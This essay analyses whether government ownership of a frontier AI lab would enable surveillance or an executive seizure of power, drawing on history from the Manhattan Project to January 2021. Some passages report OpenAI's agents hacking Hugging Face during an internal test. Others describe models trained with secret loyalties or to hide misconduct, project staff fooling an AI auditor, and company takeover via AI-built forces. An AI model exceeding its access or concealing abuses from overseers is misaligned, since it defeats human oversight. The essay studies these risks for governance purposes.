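The documented American uses are much narrower than a system that reads everyone's messages. In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out most deportations, gave Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS. The software is meant to help ICE choose whom to deport first and track who has left the country. *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, says Palantir's tools also helped the US military plan the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro.

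The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory of AI systems includes Mobile Fortify, a phone app for immigration officers. An officer photographs someone's face, and the app looks for a match in government records. Officers could always ask people for their papers, but the app lets them try to identify someone who refuses to answer.

Police can also use similar technology with fairly few mistakes. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live facial recognition cameras checked more than three million faces against a list of wanted people in the year to September 2025. The force made 962 arrests after matches and counted ten false alerts. Human officers could not have checked so many faces. But the low error rate protects only people who aren't on the list, and the government decides who goes on it.

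In September 2025 a US federal judge ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for their political speech. A senior ICE official had testified in July that analysts worked through more than 5,000 names, mostly from a website that lists people its operators accuse of hostility to Israel. The analysts, some of whom ICE had moved from work such as counterterrorism, wrote between 100 and 200 reports on student protesters and others.

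The number of analysts limited how many people ICE could investigate. AI could probably have read the public posts of all 5,000 people in an afternoon. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned to use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students. The judge could rule on investigations done by analysts or with AI, but AI would let officials harm many more people before the ruling.

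### What the government would gain by owning a lab

None of these agencies owned a frontier lab, so the critics have to show that ownership would give a government something it can't already buy or compel.

Government control of AGI would add very little to mass surveillance. The cost estimate assumed a small commercial model. If every company refused to supply one, an agency could download a freely available model and run it on its own computers. It would still need the data, but governments have obtained data from private companies before. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency asked phone companies for customers' call records without a warrant. AT&T cooperated, and the programme continued even though Qwest, a smaller company, refused.

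State ownership helped the Stasi. The Stasi-Mediathek explains that the Stasi could check the whole country's mail only because the ruling party controlled the postal ministry. Control of the post office mattered more than control of the factory that made the letter-opening machines. The equivalent of the post office today would be phone networks and messaging services. Alphabet and Meta run email or messaging services as well as AI labs, so a government that took over either company would get both. Taking over Anthropic would not give it the same access to people's private messages.

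Owning the lab would matter more for hacking, military strategy and AI research, where a president might need the best model in the world. A customer usually gets a model with the company's restrictions, although a contract can loosen them. Reason reports that OpenAI's Pentagon contract allows "all lawful purposes" and prohibits use in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance only where law or department policy already requires human control. A government that owned the lab could use models months before their release and train them not to refuse.

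A government that owned the lab would also have first claim on its computing power. The Defense Production Act already lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', which limits what ownership would add. But if a private company suddenly gave most of its computers to the Pentagon, its customers would notice and might ask why.

Secrecy is a bigger advantage for a government project. A classified project could hide its budget and even the names of the people in charge, whereas Anthropic had to publish its finances and voting arrangements before it could list on the stock market. Private contractors can keep military secrets for a long time, as Lockheed did with the F-117 stealth aircraft, which flew for seven years before the government admitted that it existed. But a frontier lab also has customers, investors and staff without security clearances.

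A private supplier can also refuse, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon wanted to use the company's models without limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The government could turn to OpenAI, so the refusal constrained it less than if Anthropic had been the only supplier. If the state owned the lab, no outside company could refuse, and any resistance would have to come from employees or another part of government.

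The critics' argument is therefore weak on surveillance, but much stronger on capabilities that only the newest models have. The earlier example used an invented 10% chance that a president who buys AI succeeds in seizing power. That figure already includes help from any AI that companies would sell, so only the extra secrecy, the unreleased models and the lack of a supplier who could refuse should raise the chance under a national project.

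Fisher would also give legislatures and courts their own AI to oversee the executive. A law creating a national project could require the project to supply Congress and the courts with the same models as the president. This would remove some of the president's advantage, provided they could verify that the models were the same.

### Could a company build its own army?

Advocates of a national project can reply that the state's current advantage in force may not last. A company with superintelligence might acquire its own armed force, as in Forethought's story of the drone army, and the government's power of arrest would then be of little use against it.

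A private force can challenge a powerful state. In June 2023 the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, seized a military headquarters in Rostov and sent an armoured column towards Moscow. The column turned back within a day. The Russian state had supplied Wagner with much of its money and weaponry. An AI company could not count on that kind of help, but superintelligence might be able to make up for the lack of that support.

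Small weapons could be enough. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 small drones in lorries inside Russia and used them to attack bombers at several air bases. The agency spent more than a year planning the operation, but a sufficiently capable AI might let a company prepare something similar with very few people.

An AI company would find it much easier to attack a government than to govern afterwards. It would still need people to pay taxes and obey its courts, while a president who seized power would already control the offices that collect taxes and enforce court rulings. The company might solve this by leaving a cooperative official in charge, but then it would need a partner inside the state.

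The reply depends mostly on how far the best lab is ahead of the government. If the police and the army can buy AI nearly as good as the lab's own, an executive with a private force faces opponents who have similar tools and far more weapons. If one lab gets a year ahead while AI is improving very quickly, the state's legal powers may not be enough to stop it, and the advocates of government control have the better argument. A government could prevent this without owning the lab, but it would have to know what the lab's unreleased models can do and be able to obtain those models in time.

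## Elections and legislatures as limits on a secret programme

A president who controlled a national AGI project would still have to face voters and Congress. But people outside the project can only object to what they know about, and officials classify projects to limit who knows about them.

| Tool | What people must know to use it | How secrecy gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | What the president has done with AI | Voters can't punish a president for a programme they have never heard of |
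| Appropriations | What the money will buy | Officials can hide the project inside a larger budget |
| Confirmation of officials | Who really runs the project | A president can give the job to an adviser or a contractor, who needs no Senate vote |
| Hearings and subpoenas | Whom to question and what to ask for | Investigators can't request a document if they don't know it exists |
| Impeachment | Evidence strong enough to persuade two-thirds of the Senate | The president's own staff hold most of the evidence |

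Control of money looks like the strongest of these tools. The US Constitution forbids the government from spending money that Congress hasn't approved, and limits army funding to two years at a time. The trillions of dollars forecast in Situational Awareness would be very hard to hide. But if the project were a joint venture, private investors could pay for most of it. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a single share sale, and a president who could direct a company like that would need much less money from Congress.

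Congressional subpoenas work better against companies than against the government. When someone defies one, Congress normally relies on the Justice Department to prosecute, and the department won't prosecute an official if the president has claimed executive privilege, the right to keep some government discussions confidential. A House committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, President Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he didn't testify until June 2021, after Trump had left office. A lab's chief executive has no such privilege, so moving AGI into the government would make subpoenas less effective.

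### Who knew about the Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner claims that neither Congress nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. He is roughly right about most of Congress, but its leaders knew, and so did one of the two vice presidents who served during the project.

Henry Wallace, vice president until January 1945, learned about the uranium research in July 1941 and attended a meeting about it with President Roosevelt that October, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. His successor, Harry Truman, spent 82 days as vice president without an official briefing on the bomb project. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, mentioned it to him on 12 April 1945, the evening he became president. Truman got a full account on 25 April, based on a report that General Leslie Groves, the project's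 director, had finished two days earlier.

Stimson and other officials told House leaders about the Manhattan Project in February 1944 and Senate leaders that June. A reporter interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* says that only seven or eight members of Congress knew about it, and that they got $800 million approved without telling their colleagues. When Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, realised that one of the members who knew had talked to a journalist, he appealed to the journalist's patriotism to keep the story out of print.

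In a secret note to Stimson, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945), Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson explained that the project's money came from the Army engineers' budget and from another called "Expediting Production". In a closed session that February, he told a House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, and he declined to answer several questions. The subcommittee did not object. Patterson later told three congressmen that he didn't know the nature of the project himself.

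Some members of Congress tried to find out more. Truman, then a senator, ran a committee investigating waste in the war effort that decided to visit the plant at Pasco in Washington state. The War Department refused, and Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Albert Engel, a congressman on the subcommittee for military spending, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told him that even dictating his letter of complaint to a stenographer had been indiscreet. Patterson then advised Stimson to show Engel what the project had spent on land, roads and housing, which Patterson thought would satisfy him for the time being. Engel and four other congressmen toured the Tennessee plant that May.

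By early 1945 the Manhattan Project employed 120,000 people, so members of Congress could hardly miss it. They asked about waste after hearing rumours of it from their constituents, but they couldn't ask whether the country should build an atomic bomb or who should decide on its use. Nor could the voters who re-elected Roosevelt in November 1944.

The United States had a good reason to keep the Manhattan Project secret, since it was at war and feared a German bomb. Roosevelt didn't use the project to gain power at home. But a president needed the cooperation of only a few legislators, fewer than ten, to spend about $2 billion in secret. The war made this easier, because military spending had passed $80 billion a year by 1945. A publicly funded AGI project in peacetime would stand out much more, although Congress could know what it cost without knowing whom its AI systems obeyed.

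### A committee with a right to know

After the war, Congress acted to stop officials from hiding atomic energy work from it again. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a civilian commission in charge and created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", which meant volunteering information without waiting to be asked. Unlike most joint committees, this one could also send bills to both chambers.

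Critics complained that the Joint Committee became the nuclear programme's patron. In 1949, when President Truman was deciding whether to build a hydrogen bomb, the commission's scientific advisers opposed it, while the committee's chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed hard for it. A few years later, committee members helped save the career of Hyman Rickover, who was building the Navy's nuclear submarines, after the Navy passed him over for promotion. By the 1970s critics also accused the committee of protecting nuclear power from questions about safety. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, soon after breaking up the commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

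The committee had plenty of information, but many of its members wanted the programme to grow. They were more likely to notice a delay in building submarines than to ask whether the commission had too much power. An AGI committee could easily develop the same attitude if its members feared losing a race with China or had the project's data centres in their districts.

Telling legislators also creates security risks. On a night train to Washington in January 1953, the physicist John Wheeler lost an extract from the committee staff's secret history of the hydrogen bomb, and the FBI never found it.

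Even so, the Joint Committee had much better access to the nuclear programme than Congress has to private AI labs. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, House Democrats could only send OpenAI 23 questions and ask for answers within two weeks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, reported that the Democrats couldn't get AI executives to testify under oath without Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker. A law setting up a national project could give Congress the Joint Committee's rights from the start. This is an advantage of public custody, though Congress could also pass a law requiring private labs to report.

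### The Church Committee

Congress watched the intelligence agencies much less closely than it watched the nuclear programme. A few senior members supervised the CIA informally and asked few questions. In 1956 one of them, Senator Leverett Saltonstall, told the Senate there were things about the agency he would rather not know.

This changed after the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in December 1974 that the CIA had spied illegally on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War. The next month the Senate voted 82 to 4 for an investigation, led by Senator Frank Church. His committee found that the CIA had opened Americans' letters for about 20 years and that the FBI had tried to destroy Martin Luther King's reputation. It also found that three telegraph companies had been giving the National Security Agency (NSA) and its predecessors copies of international telegrams since 1945.

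The telegram programme ran for 30 years under presidents of both parties. Voters elected 15 Congresses during that time without hearing about it.

The Church Committee is probably the best example of Congress bringing a secret programme under control. Both chambers set up permanent intelligence committees, and a 1978 law required the government to get warrants from a special court for much of its spying inside the country. But the investigation started with a leak to a newspaper rather than routine oversight, and it came just after the Watergate scandal, when the presidency was unusually weak.

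The committee also needed people who could talk, and it questioned about 800 witnesses. If AI did most of a project's work, a committee would have far fewer people to question. The AI systems could leave much better records than people do, but only if someone required them to and stopped the project's managers from editing the records.

### Telling only a few leaders

In October 2001, after the 9/11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without the warrants that the 1978 law required. The White House told the leaders of the two intelligence committees, and later sometimes the party leaders in each chamber. Together they are known as the Gang of Eight.

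The legislators briefed on the programme couldn't discuss it with their staff, an engineer or most of their colleagues. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand because he couldn't show the letter to a typist. He explained that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. He kept a sealed copy to prove that he had objected.

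*The New York Times* learned of the surveillance before the November 2004 presidential election, in which Bush won a second term, but didn't publish the story until December 2005, after the government had argued that publication would damage national security. In 2008 Congress legalised much of the surveillance and protected the phone companies from lawsuits.

Members of Congress can reveal a secret to the public in the course of their legislative work, because the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. Members rarely do this, partly because they could lose access to other secrets. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions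 of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not "wittingly". Wyden knew that the answer was false but didn't correct it in public. Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked the evidence three months later.

Briefings like these would be even less useful for AGI. Someone could tell eight legislators that a model had passed every test for secret loyalties, but without technical advisers the legislators could not judge whether the tests were any good.

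### Investigating on the CIA's own computers

In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began investigating how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. The investigators had technical and legal staff and, eventually, more than six million pages of documents. But the CIA insisted that they read the documents in a building it controlled, on computers it supplied. In 2010 the agency removed about 900 documents or pages that it had already handed over.

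The staff also found an internal CIA review that supported some of their criticisms. CIA employees searched the part of the computer network reserved for the Senate to find out how the staff had obtained it. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, made the search public in March 2014. John Brennan, the CIA's director, denied that the agency had hacked the Senate, but in July its own inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the committee's files. Brennan apologised. The CIA had asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges against the Senate's staff, but the department charged nobody on either side.

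Investigators of a national AGI project would probably have to accept similar conditions. The models would be too dangerous to copy to an office in Congress, so the investigators would have to test them on the project's computers. The project could then watch every test, work out what the investigators suspected, and give them a different version of the model.

In December 2014, Feinstein's committee published its findings in a summary of more than 500 pages. President Obama had banned the interrogation methods almost six years earlier.

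### How far AI could advance between elections

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. There are two years between congressional elections, enough time for six doublings:

2⁶ = 64.

If this continued, AI that could do an hour's work at the time of one election could do 64 hours' work by the next, or about a week and a half of a full-time job.

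The calculation extrapolates a recent trend, and other estimates differ widely. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the research organisation METR put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Over two years, the faster rate would mean nearly 300-fold growth and the slower one about 13-fold. METR also says its current tests can't reliably measure tasks longer than 16 hours. And AI that can work alone for 64 times as long isn't 64 times as useful for seizing power.

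Even the slowest of these rates would still be a problem for Congress. The Church Committee took 15 months to investigate and report. In that time, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about fivefold at the 196-day rate and 13-fold at Anthropic's rate. By the time a similar investigation reported, the project could already have replaced the models that the report described.

Legislatures can act much faster when everyone can see what happened. The House impeached Trump a week after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, and South Korea's National Assembly could vote against martial law within hours because the president had announced it on television. Much of the delay in the secret cases came from having to find out what the government was doing.

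### What Congress did about AI in 2026

By the end of November 2026, Congress had passed no law restricting frontier AI. A House committee approved 11 bills in July that contained most of a bipartisan AI package, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-wrote the package, calling the process "frustratingly slow". In the Senate, John Kennedy tried to rush through a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down their most advanced models. He needed unanimous consent, and *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) reports that Rand Paul's objection blocked the bill. Paul wanted a committee to study superintelligence first.

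The main bills aimed to control companies. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power. Both would help a responsible president stop a dangerous lab, but they would do little to restrain a reckless president, because the officials who could order a shutdown would report to the president.

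The AI Kill Switch Act would also leave out some of the most worrying systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers expensive models that a company offers to others and that earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A secret government project that sold nothing would presumably be exempt. The bill also seems not to cover the July attack on Hugging Face that inspired it, since the attack began during an internal test with a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

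Voters then changed who controlled Congress on 3 November, when the Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and took at least 259 of the 435 House seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. *Voters Give Democrats Control of Congress in Rebuke to Trump* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a separate survey in which about seven in ten respondents thought Congress did too little to check the president.

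The election had a large effect on oversight but will probably have a smaller one on legislation. From 3 January 2027 Democrats will run the committees and can issue subpoenas without Republican help. They can also reject Trump's nominees. But Trump opposes mandatory rules for AI and has promised to become "Mr. Veto", as NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported. Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to bring most bills to a vote, and about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

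Democrats have promised many investigations. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Committee leaders have already asked five companies to report dangerous AI behaviour within 48 hours of detecting it, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* Lau and colleagues also expect Democrats to investigate federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance.

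It is less clear who will lead this work. Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a special Senate committee on AI, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee of both chambers, but on 1 December he lost the contest for Senate leader to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position. In the House, some future committee chairs have lobbied against a special panel because it would take work from their own committees.

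The investigation furthest along in late November concerned Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the directors. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) record complaints from both parties in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, asked who in the government had spoken to the board and what they had said. Huang was due to testify to a Senate committee on 3 December, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was no longer on the witness list.

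Congress could ask these questions because Nvidia's board, unlike the managers of a classified project, had to announce who was running the company. House Democrats knew to question OpenAI because the companies had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Even so, Democrats can't issue subpoenas until almost six months after the attack. At Anthropic's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would nearly triple in that time.

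### Using AI to help Congress keep up

The best reply to the problem of speed is Fisher's proposal that Congress use AI too. He thinks new laws alone won't be enough to control an executive branch run with superintelligence, and he would design oversight on the assumption that voters will one day elect a tyrant.

AI could make some of this work cheaper. If the six million pages from the CIA had 300 words each, they would come to about 2.4 billion tokens. AI could read them and take notes for about $2,600 at the prices used earlier to estimate the cost of mass surveillance, and it might find in a day what took the Senate's staff years.

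Reading was only part of the delay. After voting in April 2014 to release its findings, the committee spent eight months arguing with the CIA and the White House about what to black out. Better software wouldn't have ended that argument or brought back the missing documents. Congress would need a legal right to see the project's records, a way to detect changes to them, and somebody other than the project's director to decide what could be published.

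Congress would also need AI it could trust. If the national project supplied the models, it might have trained them to overlook its own misconduct. Models from independent companies would be safer, but if the project had absorbed all the leading labs, Congress would be left with older or weaker ones. Congress would also need its own engineers to check whichever models it used. In 1995, to save money, it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on such subjects.

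AI might help most with the problem Rockefeller faced. An AI auditor could read all of a project's records, including those too secret for legislators, and report only whether it had found a breach of the law. More people could then learn about an abuse without learning how to build the weapon. Nobody has shown that such an auditor would be reliable, and the project would have strong reasons to try to fool it. Congress would still need a majority willing to act on the auditor's warnings, even when the president came from their own party.

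## What happens when the government changes hands

Even if a president obeys every limit Congress sets, the government will still have the AI when that president's four or eight years are over. A lawful successor could abuse the system, or the president who already controls it could refuse to leave. The remedies for these two dangers can conflict. A complete handover on inauguration day makes it harder for the old president to stay in power, but it also gives a bad successor full control immediately.

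### Trusting the office

When the president who starts a national AGI project leaves office, its data centres, models and legal powers pass to whoever wins next. So however good that first president's character, anyone who supports the project has to trust the office even under the worst candidate who could plausibly win it.

During the Church Committee's hearings, Senator Walter Mondale asked whether the NSA "could be used by President 'A' in the future" to spy on Americans and suppress dissent, according to the National Constitution Center's *Looking back at the Church Committee*. The question applied whatever people thought of Gerald Ford, the president at the time.

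Frank Church had given a similar warning on television in August 1975. He accepted that the United States needed to intercept foreign messages, but said the government could turn the same technology on Americans at any time. If a dictator ever took charge, he said in a passage reproduced on a College of Wooster website, this technology could allow "total tyranny". Americans couldn't fight back, he said in remarks quoted in the Village Voice's *No Place to Hide*, because the government could find out about even the most private attempt to organise resistance.

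Edward Snowden updated Church's warning in June 2013, when he was identified as the source of the NSA leaks (Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras, 2013, *Edward Snowden*). In a filmed interview, transcribed in Rap Genius' *Interview On NSA Whistleblowing (Full Transcript)*, he said that only policy restrained the surveillance. He said a newly elected leader would one day point to some crisis and "flip the switch", and the result would be "turnkey tyranny". Church had pictured a dictator, but Snowden's leader wins an election and then only has to change some internal rules, because earlier governments have already built the surveillance system.

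Snowden underrated the law, since in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records that he had exposed. But President Bush had earlier bypassed the law requiring warrants for surveillance, so legal limits don't reliably bind a successor either.

New presidents also tend to inherit more power than their predecessors did. The Institute for Law & AI argues that presidential power has grown under one president after another, partly because of new technology. Abraham Lincoln, for example, used the telegraph to take closer command of the army during the Civil War.

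### The odds over several presidencies

Suppose each new presidency carries a 5% chance of a leader who would misuse a national AGI system. The chance that five in a row are all safe is 0.95 multiplied by itself five times, so the chance of at least one dangerous president is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

Since Ford left office, a new presidency has begun about every six years, so five would cover roughly three decades. The 5% is invented, and the total depends heavily on it:

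| Chance in each presidency | At least one in five | At least one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% |

The formula assumes that the presidencies are independent, so that one president being dangerous doesn't change the odds for the next. They probably aren't independent, because much the same parties pick the candidates each time and much the same voters choose between them. Suppose there is an even chance that this process is sound and never produces a dangerous president, or unsound and produces one 10% of the time. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one dangerous president over five presidencies falls to about 20%, because dangerous presidents are more likely to occur in the same country. In the extreme case, where a country gets either five dangerous presidents or none, that chance is only 5%.

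The formula also holds the risk constant, but a more powerful office might attract worse candidates. If the risk rose by one percentage point each time, from 5% to 9%, the total risk would be about 30%.

Nine new presidencies have begun since Church's warning without bringing the total tyranny he feared. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence against a risk as low as 5% per new presidency, because all nine would then avoid tyranny 63% of the time. Even with a 20% risk, all nine would avoid it 13% of the time.

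### Why losers accept defeat

A new government can take over an AGI system only if the incumbent hands it over. In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski calls a regime democratic only if its people are free to choose and remove their governments. He has spent much of his career studying why a government backed by an army would agree to leave office.

His answer in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, an essay from 1999, starts with an imaginary country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. The winner takes more than half of whatever there is to share out, the loser gets the rest, and they toss again when the term ends. The loser could rebel. But rebellion is costly and the loser may well win a later toss, so it is often better to wait. The winner has a reason to toss again too, because refusing might provoke a violent uprising. Both sides keep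 to the rules as long as

D(winner) > R(winner) and D(loser) > R(loser),

where D is what each side expects to get from democracy, now and in future rounds, and R is what it expects to get from a fight. Nobody in this country feels a duty to obey the coin. The prospect of taking turns is enough to keep the peace.

Unlike a coin toss, a vote shows each side how many people might resist it. Przeworski admits that votes stop being a good guide to who would win a fight once warfare becomes "professionalized and technical". If the army were made up of machines, votes would be almost no guide at all.

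Control of AGI would change both how much a defeated president loses by leaving office and the chance that an attempt to stay succeeds. Suppose the president values permanent power at 100, a failed attempt to keep it at −100, and leaving quietly to wait for another turn at 50. An attempt with probability *p* of success is worth 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is more than 50 only if *p* is above 75%. Now suppose the successor will take over an AGI that could keep the loser's party out for good. Waiting might then be worth only 10, so an attempt becomes attractive once *p* is above 55%. The same AGI, while still in the outgoing president's hands, might also have raised *p* from 20% to 80%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a president could decide to stay mainly out of fear of what the other side would do.

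Przeworski's essay also gives a reason to doubt that a written agreement would solve this. No agreement can cover every situation, so someone has to decide the cases it leaves open. If one ruler always decides them, that ruler can use each decision to become stronger and eventually break the agreement. Democracies deal with this by letting the power to decide change hands. A law on a national AGI project would leave a huge number of cases open, since nobody can list in advance everything a superintelligence could do. A government that decided those cases for a single four-year term might be able to keep that power permanently.

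His evidence is partly reassuring, though all of it comes from a world in which rulers needed other people's cooperation. As of the late 1990s, no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per head than Argentina had in 1976, and the United States is several times richer than that. But presidential democracies had an expected life of 21 years, compared with 72 for parliamentary ones, and two-thirds of the presidents who ran for re-election won. More recently, in the European Center for Populism Studies' *Professor Przeworski*, he denied that democracy faces a worldwide crisis and said people care a great deal about being able to choose who governs them.

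### The transfer of power in 2020–21

Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* uses Przeworski's work to challenge Americans' long-held assumption that losing candidates in an old democracy will accept defeat. Donald Trump lost the 2020 presidential election and tried to stay in office. He had no AGI, so his attempt shows whose cooperation a president without AGI needs to stay in office after losing.

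The best evidence comes from the January 6th Select Committee's *Executive Summary*, which describes a plan to use the Justice Department to cast doubt on the 2020 election. Jeffrey Clark, an official there, drafted a letter falsely telling Georgia's legislature that the department had "significant concerns" about the election. The acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, and his deputy, Richard Donoghue, refused to sign it, so Trump offered Rosen's job to Clark.

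They met in the Oval Office on 3 January 2021. Donoghue warned that the department's entire leadership would resign and that hundreds of others might follow. Steven Engel, another senior official, said Clark would be running a "graveyard". Trump withdrew the offer and told Clark that he wouldn't get anything done because the bureaucracy would "eat [him] alive".

Many other people refused as well:

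| Who refused | What they refused to do | Could an AI workforce have replaced them? |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department leaders | Cast doubt on the election in a letter to Georgia | Mostly, since they worked for the president |
| Georgia's secretary of state | "Find" 11,780 votes | No, Georgia's voters elected him |
| Legislative leaders in Arizona and Michigan | Help to overturn their states' results | No, they answered to their states |
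| Vice President Mike Pence | Reject lawful electoral votes | No, the Constitution gives him the role |
| Judges in more than 60 cases | Reverse the outcome | No, though officials had to respect their rulings |

AI would have weakened the first refusal the most, but wouldn't have eliminated it. If the officials had carried out their threat to resign, an AI workforce could have kept the department running, but losing every senior official in two days would still have been a scandal. The state officials would have been harder to get around, because American states run their own elections. A president with AGI would still have had to coerce or ignore them.

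House Republicans' *Initial Findings Report* accuses the committee of using "uncorroborated, cherry-picked evidence" to blame Trump for the violence on 6 January. That objection has less force against the account of the Oval Office meeting, which rests on testimony from several people Trump had appointed.

Trump also considered having officials seize voting machines. His attorney general rejected the idea, and the Department of Homeland Security turned down a request from his lawyer, Rudy Giuliani. Griffing's *'I Should Have'* reports that in January 2026 Trump said he regretted not ordering the National Guard to seize them, although he wasn't sure the Guard was "sophisticated enough". AI could supply the expertise he thought the Guard might lack.

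The handover of military command in January 2021 worked because command belonged to the office of president. On 12 January the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the armed forces that Joe Biden would become commander-in-chief on the 20th. Trump flew to Florida on the morning of the 20th with an officer carrying the nuclear briefcase, and his launch codes stopped working at noon. A military AI would need an equally firm rule about who the president is, and a source for that information outside the White House. Otherwise an incumbent could stay in command of the AI by not updating its record of who is president.

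Trump eventually got the second chance that losers have in Przeworski's theory. Carter (2026), in *Trump's 2020 election loss empowered second term*, reports that the journalists Maggie Haberman and Jonathan Swan think losing made his later presidency stronger. Swan thinks Covid-19 and inflation would have "hobbled" him if he had won in 2020. A loser who could foresee such a comeback would have good reason to leave office and wait, but much less reason if the winner were about to take control of an AGI.

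### AGI and the handover in January 2029

The next presidential term begins on 20 January 2029, and the Constitution bars Trump from being elected again. Several forecasts put AGI close to that date. *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*, from the technology and national security think tank SCSP, referred to an "AGI Presidency" before his second term began. Daniel Kokotajlo has given 2029 as his median forecast. If he is about right, the government could build AGI under one president and hand it to the next within months.

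AI 2027, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes such a handover. In one of its endings, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, controlled by a committee that includes the president and several allies. The committee gives both parties the same access to AI campaign advice, partly out of idealism and partly because its members fear whistleblowers. The vice president is trailing badly in March but wins easily in November, after the government has announced superhuman AI and a peace deal with China. Although the scenario isn't evidence, it gives a good reason to think that equal access to advice wouldn't remove the advantage of the party in power, because only the government can use the AI to govern.

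The scenario treats power-sharing between the committee and elected politicians as temporary. Sooner or later the committee would have to give up control of the AI or use it to end democracy, and the scenario presents both outcomes as plausible.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox explain that the plan depends on a verified deal between the United States and China. Under the plan, the inaugurations of 2029, 2033 and 2037 would all take place before superintelligence. The delay would let politicians write the rules before they knew who would benefit, though it wouldn't make later presidents more trustworthy. A party that might lose the next election has a good reason to limit the winner's powers, but it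 loses that reason once it expects to hold both the presidency and the AGI.

### When a company changes hands

Company leaders usually have no fixed terms. A board can remove a chief executive, though OpenAI's board did so in 2023 and he was reinstated within days. Shareholders can't vote out a founder who controls most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, has run Meta since 2004, through five presidencies. Changing leaders less often gives a company fewer chances of getting a bad one, but a bad leader also doesn't have to leave by any set date.

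Owners can also sell a lab without giving its staff or the public a say in who buys it. DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014, then spent years trying unsuccessfully to win more independence. The US government can block a foreign buyer on national security grounds, and competition authorities can object to a merger, but nobody checks whether an American buyer is fit to control AGI.

Bankruptcy offers even less protection, because the people selling the assets have to raise money for creditors. When FTX collapsed in 2022, it owned about 8% of Anthropic. Its bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024, and the largest buyer belonged to Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. Those shares reportedly carried no votes, but a bankrupt lab's models and computers could also be sold to the highest bidder.

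A leader's death or illness doesn't have to cause a crisis. Apple passed smoothly from Steve Jobs to Tim Cook in August 2011, six weeks before Jobs died. Succession can be messier when a family controls the company. South Korean courts found that Samsung's Lee Jae-yong paid bribes to get the president's help in taking over from his ailing father.

Companies are worse than democracies at choosing successors the public can accept, but they are better protected against a leader who refuses to leave, as long as courts and police can still enforce a dismissal.

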